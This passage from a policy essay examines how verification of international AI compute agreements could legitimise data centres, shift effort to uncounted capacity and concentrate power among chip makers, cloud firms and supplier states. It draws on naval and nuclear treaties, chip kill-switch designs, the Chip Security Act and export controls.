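Critics of nuclear arms control have made a broader version of the preservation argument. In "The Ideology of Nuclear Order" (2021), Kjølv Egeland argues that the idea of a managed nuclear order has helped to legitimise the position of the nuclear-armed states. On this view, treaties and inspections make the weapons seem to be under responsible control, and promising eventual disarmament makes it easier to postpone. Diplomats can sincerely want fewer weapons and still make the remaining ones seem normal.

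The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly supports the criticism. The treaty obliges the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to negotiate towards disarmament, yet all five still have nuclear weapons more than fifty years after it took effect. In 2017, partly out of frustration with this record, 122 governments adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

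Defenders of arms control can reply that governments built arsenals without treaties to legitimize them. The American stockpile reached about 31,000 warheads in 1967, before either superpower had agreed to limit its arsenal. The world total peaked at around 70,000 in the mid-1980s and has since fallen to about 12,000. The end of the Cold War explains much of that fall, but inspected treaties helped the two sides make the cuts and trust that they were real.

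The promises can also help critics. Governments that wanted a ban could quote the nuclear powers' own commitment to disarm, which they couldn't have done without a treaty. Egeland's supporters might answer that the commitment has produced many speeches and few results. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody can observe the same decades without the treaties.

Legitimation would work differently for AI. The industry already has hundreds of millions of customers and doesn't need a treaty to make its products respectable, but it may need help getting the public to accept its data centres. Fist and colleagues worry that a public backlash could lead to broad bans on new ones. If inspection reassured voters, companies might get permission to build clusters that a town or national government would otherwise have refused. This is probably the most plausible way for verification to preserve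 capacity, and it would work even if inspectors learned nothing useful. If the inspectors did their jobs well, though, voters might be right to feel reassured.

### Limits as targets, and effort that moves elsewhere

Limits can also preserve a capacity by giving governments something to build up to. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted the number and total size of battleships and made the great powers scrap dozens of them. It didn't limit the number of cruisers, but it limited each one to a displacement of 10,000 tons and to guns no larger than 8 inches. Many earlier cruisers had been much smaller. The main naval powers were soon building cruisers at or near both limits, and these ships became known as "treaty cruisers".

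The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed part of the gap by limiting total cruiser tonnage, with separate allowances for ships with guns larger or smaller than 6.1 inches. The United States and Japan then designed large cruisers with fifteen guns of about 6 inches, which put these ships in the smaller-gun category. Japan later refitted its ships with 8-inch guns.

The cruiser limit was only one reason for bigger cruisers. Britain had already built some of nearly 10,000 tons, and the negotiators chose a limit that let it keep them. The battleship limits worked as intended for more than a decade. The treaty moved some effort into cruisers, but there is little sign that the additional cruisers were worth as much as the battleships the powers gave up.

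The SALT negotiators made a similar choice in 1972, when they froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union then put several warheads on each missile, each able to hit a different target. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s, while the number of missile launchers barely changed.

The agreement explains at most part of the increase. The United States had tested multiple warheads in 1968 and begun deploying them in 1970, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. A separate treaty in 1972 strictly limited those defences, yet deployment continued. The launcher freeze did not restrict the programme and perhaps made it more attractive, since each permitted launcher could now carry more warheads. Later treaties limited warheads, once negotiators had found ways to count them.

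In both cases negotiators limited what was easiest to count, and some of the effort moved to what they had not counted. Compute also appeals to negotiators because it is easy to count, but Finke expects better data and algorithms to keep improving AI even if compute is capped. Developers could also train existing models further.

Scher and colleagues try to block these routes. They would set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that predate the agreement, restrict research into more efficient methods, and allow only approved techniques in training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Each rule makes it harder to move effort elsewhere, but it also gives inspectors more to examine, including what researchers are thinking about. Negotiators may accept some movement, as they did with cruisers, if the activity that remains is less dangerous than the one they stopped.

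A cap on chips could become a target in another way. Suppose one country had 2 million accelerators, another had 500,000, and both agreed to a ceiling of 2 million each. The second might feel entitled to build up to the ceiling, and the total could rise from 2.5 million to 4 million without either country breaking the agreement. The total might have risen further with no ceiling. Ceilings also don't always have this effect, since most members of the Chemical Weapons Convention make no use of their one-tonne allowance for the most dangerous chemicals. The difference is presumably demand, as few governments want nerve agents for their laboratories and nearly all want AI chips. Negotiators could reduce the problem by freezing each country at its current level, although a country that was behind would be less willing to sign.

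### How much verification could add

AI infrastructure is growing quickly without any international verification regime. In 2025 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects, much of it on data centres, and they planned to spend considerably more in 2026. In July 2025 Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that AI compute would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

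Inspection itself would add very little to this. An AI inspectorate with ten times the OPCW's annual budget of about €80 million would cost a little over 0.2 per cent of what those four companies spent in 2025. If checking increased the number of accelerators by 1 per cent, that would equal about three days of growth at the tenfold rate. A provider might need 7 per cent more accelerators for sampled proofs of inference, which would equal about three weeks of growth.

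An agreement's limits could remove far more capacity. If they reduced growth over two years from tenfold to fivefold, the stock of compute would end up half as large. Verification would then have to attract enough extra investment to more than double that stock for the agreement to leave more capacity than there would have been without it. Support from reassured voters and sales to new export customers might bring in some of that investment, but probably not if developers had also lost permission to train larger models.

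The answer could be different for a weak agreement. If governments required only declarations, and public confidence in those declarations prevented a moratorium on new data centres, the stock of chips could end up larger than it would have been without the agreement. At the tenfold rate, there would be about three times as many chips after a year without a moratorium as after a year with one, and a government that later decided to break out could use all of them.

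## Who gains power from a verification regime

An agreement can shrink the world's stock of AI chips and still leave the remaining chips with fewer owners. It can also create power that doesn't come from owning chips, such as the power to decide who may buy them or to turn them off. Those most likely to gain power are chip makers and cloud companies, the states that control the supply chain, and developers that are already large.

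### Companies that inspectors would rely on

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by whether they monitor, verify or enforce, and rates each on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Several of the deployable ones depend on cloud companies, which already record how many chips a customer rents, for how long and with what network, for billing. Software trained on data from computing clusters has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Cloud companies can also suspend a customer's account.

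A government that relied on these methods would ask Amazon, Microsoft and Google to watch, and sometimes cut off, developers whose models compete with their own. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that a registry of advanced chips could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The last four also train large models. Banks do a similar job when they report suspected money laundering, but they rarely compete with the customers they report.

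An international treaty would depend more on chip makers. Ansari's design for a treaty with its own inspectorate centers on six mechanisms: meters inside chips, proofs of training, sealed processors that certify a chip's work, off-switches, physical inspection, and controls on chipmaking equipment. Governments could use physical inspection today and have some of the equipment controls in place, but the other four mechanisms still need research. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms treaties need most are also the least mature. Physical inspection is a large exception, because past treaties relied on it heavily. Ansari's ratings of the mechanisms come from his own reading of published work, not from a survey of experts.

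Ansari also argues that hardware governance depends on chip production staying concentrated. TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominate the most advanced manufacturing, so a few governments could require a meter in nearly every new AI chip. He cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Counting from April 2026, that point would come between late 2031 and spring 2034. In his projections, the leverage from concentrated production erodes between about 2032 and 2036, so the meters could arrive too late.

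Any design that builds a meter or a switch into the chip therefore presupposes a concentrated industry. One could further argue, though this is a reconstruction, that such a design would keep the industry concentrated. A government whose inspections depended on three manufacturers would have a reason to discourage a fourth, and could do so effectively by restricting the sale of chipmaking machines. Mandatory approval of chip designs would be another hurdle for new companies. But the industry became concentrated without a treaty, over decades and at a cost that Belfield puts in the trillions of dollars. Strict controls can also speed up a rival's own innovation, as they do in a model by Yoon and colleagues that Ansari cites. And inspectors could still visit data centres and read power meters if there were fifty chip manufacturers.

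### A chip that reports and a chip that can be switched off

A reporting chip works like an electricity meter. It counts operations and signs the record, but it doesn't limit what its owner can run. If the record shows a violation, other governments have to decide how to respond. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations and power use, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, and Ansari thinks they would do little to stop an owner from falsifying them.

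A chip with an off-switch needs permission to keep working. In a design by James Petrie, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip each hold an allowance that runs down with use. A signed licence tops up the allowance, and if it runs out, the circuits introduce faults that make the chip useless. Ten thousand of these circuits would use about 0.5 per cent of an H100's transistors, though Ansari suspects that properly secured ones would be larger. A milder scheme described by RAND would slow an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal speed, so a 29-day training run would take about eight years.

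Whoever issues the licences can stop chips from running by withholding a renewal, without evidence of a violation. The issuer could do this during a trade dispute or a war, and the chips might be running hospital software. Other governments would know this, so the threat alone could win concessions. Inspectors don't have this power. The IAEA can report that a state has broken its commitments, but it can't shut down a reactor remotely. For this reason, Ansari considers the main objection to remote disabling to be political, and expects many states to find it unacceptable.

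The usual safeguard is to require approval from several governments. Petrie and colleagues suggest that operating licences could require the consent of all or most of a defined group. The protection this gives depends on the exact rule. The table assumes a group of five governments, one of which owns the chips.

| Rule | Who can stop the chips | Who can keep them running |
|---|---|---|
| **Renewal needs all five** | Any one government | Only all five together |
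| **Renewal needs three** | Any three that refuse | Any three that agree |
| **Disabling needs all five** | Only all five, including the owner | Any one government, including the owner |

Requiring unanimous renewal gives every member a kill switch, while requiring unanimity to disable protects the owner so well that the switch would never work against it. A majority rule avoids both problems, but if three of the five members are close allies, they can vote as a bloc. Ansari lists how to choose signatories and what to do when one doesn't respond among the unsolved problems. He reported in April 2026 that no prototype of multi-party control existed.

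### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers have so far preferred tracking AI chips to requiring off switches in them. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require some way of detecting when exported AI chips end up in countries such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from Bill Huizenga's office. People familiar with the talks told Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed in early December 2026 to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

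Huizenga (2026) offered *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* in June, and the final wording may differ. The amendment's acceptable methods include on-site audits, location checks over a network and written attestations. Commerce could keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. The amendment says that it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, or geofencing that stops a chip from working outside an approved area, but this is weaker than banning such features. Within two years, Commerce would also have to study further methods of preventing "unauthorized use", a term that could cover much more than a chip's location.

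Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the most discussed kind of location check. A trusted "landmark" server sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres, because light can't travel further and back in that time. It therefore can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away. It could still be training a prohibited model in Malaysia, since the reply contains no information about what the chip is computing.

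These checks would serve American export policy. The June text exempts chips inside the United States and gives China no matching right to learn where American chips are. In a House Foreign Affairs Committee release, a supporter described the aim as defending "our advantage over China". As introduced, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) envisions American technology as the foundation of the global AI ecosystem. A mutual agreement could use the same timing method, but Chinese inspectors would need to be able to run servers that check chips in Virginia or Texas.

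The bill could also favour some companies over others. A cloud company headquartered in the United States could attest that it still controls its chips abroad, but a foreign company could do so only if the Commerce Department judged it reliable. Nvidia has announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show chip locations for government audits. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. If the software becomes standard, the US government will depend on Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, for evidence about Nvidia's own customers.

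### What compliance costs, and who can afford it

A high compute threshold spares small developers the cost of inspection. It can still protect the companies above it from competition if the cost of complying discourages smaller ones from crossing it.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Commerce Department would need the equivalent of ten more employees to carry out the bill, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. Companies would spend less than $214 million a year answering the department's requests for information, the level above which federal law treats a private mandate as expensive. But the estimate excludes conditions attached to export licences, which could include trackers and audits, so most of the cost to exporters may be missing. Lost sales could matter more than any of these costs. Nvidia said in July that a proposal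 to restrict shipments to Southeast Asia could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

None of this measures how much crossing a training threshold would cost a developer. Belfield expects compliance to cost a small fraction of developing a frontier model, which is plausible, but he gives no figures. Ansari leaves economic costs out of his assessment.

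An invented example suggests that a fixed inspection cost would weigh most on developers with the smallest covered runs. Suppose inspection costs every covered developer $5 million a year. At $2 an hour for each accelerator, a training run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $1.4 billion, so inspection adds less than 0.5 per cent. Inspection adds 36 per cent for a newcomer whose first model takes 10^25 FLOP and costs about $14 million to train. If better algorithms then led governments to lower the threshold to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, inspection would cost about ten times as much as the smallest covered run. Governments could reduce this effect by making duties lighter for smaller runs or by paying for the inspections themselves.

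A ban on large runs would give incumbents a bigger advantage. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit new runs above 10^24 FLOP but leave existing models in use. A company that had already trained a model with 10^26 FLOP could keep selling it, and no newcomer could lawfully match that run. The treaty's restrictions on research into better methods would also make it harder to catch up with less compute. The limit itself creates this advantage, so an unverified ban would too, at least against competitors who obeyed. Governments could require the owners of such models to sell access on equal terms, but that would mean regulating prices as well as compute.

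The same companies would also lose the most, since they have the money and chips to train the next generation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for pacing is therefore hard to interpret, because it fits both a wish to protect their market and a fear of what they are building.

### Members, suppliers and outsiders

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so no other country can gain that status by testing later. All other members give up nuclear weapons and accept full inspection.

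Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that an International AI Agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. The proposal is fairer than the nuclear treaty in that membership would depend on present conduct, so a state excluded one year could qualify the next. Belfield still expects critics to call the division between members and non-members unfair, and names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as large importers that might resent it.

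Excluded states could still buy ordinary chips, since the restricted ones make up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips, and they could apply again after changing their rules. Belfield wants the agency to share the benefits of AI as well as monitor safeguards. But access to advanced chips is the main incentive he offers states to join, so outsiders would presumably receive much less. Their position would also worsen as each new generation of chips makes the old ones less competitive.

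The states that supply the chips would be in a stronger position than ordinary members. Belfield notes that the key companies are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and that only a small group would need to participate actively in the agreement. These suppliers could stop selling to Saudi Arabia if it broke the rules, but if the United States did, the others would have to withhold machines or manufacturing from the country that helps protect most of them. The suppliers might apply the rules unevenly, as the nuclear suppliers did in 2008 when, after the United States campaigned for it, they made an exception for India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

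Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. China's access to advanced chips would then depend on its rivals' verdict. He also explores a US-led public-private partnership that would eventually absorb other frontier projects, which would openly concentrate training capacity. He argues that training may soon cost tens of billions of dollars, which would leave the field to a few companies or governments anyway. He also argues that a joint project could be more legitimate than either.

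### How export controls concentrate power without verification

Belfield expects some critics to see his agreement as hostile to China. He replies that current export controls cut off all access to advanced chips, whereas the agreement would offer a way to loosen them if China's assurances could be verified. He adds that critics have to take the controls into account because they affect the whole world market and will last for the foreseeable future. Recent American policy supports his prediction that the controls will last. The defence package contains two other bills besides the Chip Security Act. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would compel allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).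 Eastland reports that American officials would negotiate with the allies before applying the controls beyond American borders, and that companies such as the Dutch firm ASML would need Washington's permission to service restricted machines.

The United States can also control chips that are already abroad. A Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November may require a foreign data-centre operator to get a licence before using certain chips already on its site to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The rule relies on legal penalties, so it doesn't require a way to switch the chips off remotely.

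An agreement based on verified conduct could spread access more widely than these controls do. The *Chip Security Act* (2025), from Bill Huizenga's office, makes a similar argument, suggesting that better detection of smuggling could allow larger shipments to more partner countries. The June text calls for Commerce to recommend changes of this kind. For China, though, the defence package combines closer tracking with tighter bans. Verification will reduce exclusion only if governments agree to sell to a rival that passes inspection, and none of the three bills commits Washington to doing so.

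### Which guardrails exist

Baker and colleagues recommend narrow scope, extensive vetting of monitoring devices, and approval by several parties before any enforcement action. Petrie and colleagues add open hardware designs. Some of these guardrails are much closer to practical use than others.

| Concern | Guardrail | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| **One state switches off another's chips** | Approval by several governments | Proposals only, as of April 2026 |
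| **Security hardware hides a secret function** | Designs that anyone can inspect | OpenTitan and Caliptra, open designs for small security processors. The sealed processor that would use them is still a proposal |
| **Monitoring devices steal secrets** | Devices that both sides vet | A warhead detector built by Britain and Norway. Suitable network taps for AI clusters still need development |
| **Inspection spreads to ordinary computing** | Limits on what inspectors may examine | Thresholds and exemptions in laws and bills |

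A Chinese engineer could read every line of an open chip design and still not know whether the factory had made the chip as drawn. Ansari thinks states pose a more serious threat by inserting a backdoor during design or manufacture than by tampering with individual chips, because a backdoor could affect an entire production run. Inspectors would need to compare sample chips with the design, and Baker and colleagues list finding a reliable way to do this as an open research problem.

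A narrow scope is the easiest guardrail to adopt and probably the easiest to remove. A legislature can quickly lower the compute threshold, and as algorithms improve it will sometimes have good reason to. A later, less restrained government could also use a switch already built into millions of chips, so leaving the switch out is a stronger protection than promising not to use it.

Ansari argues that hardware doesn't have to resist every attack by a state, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. This standard fits a design without switches, so governments would have to respond themselves, through sanctions for example, which is slower than cutting off a licence.
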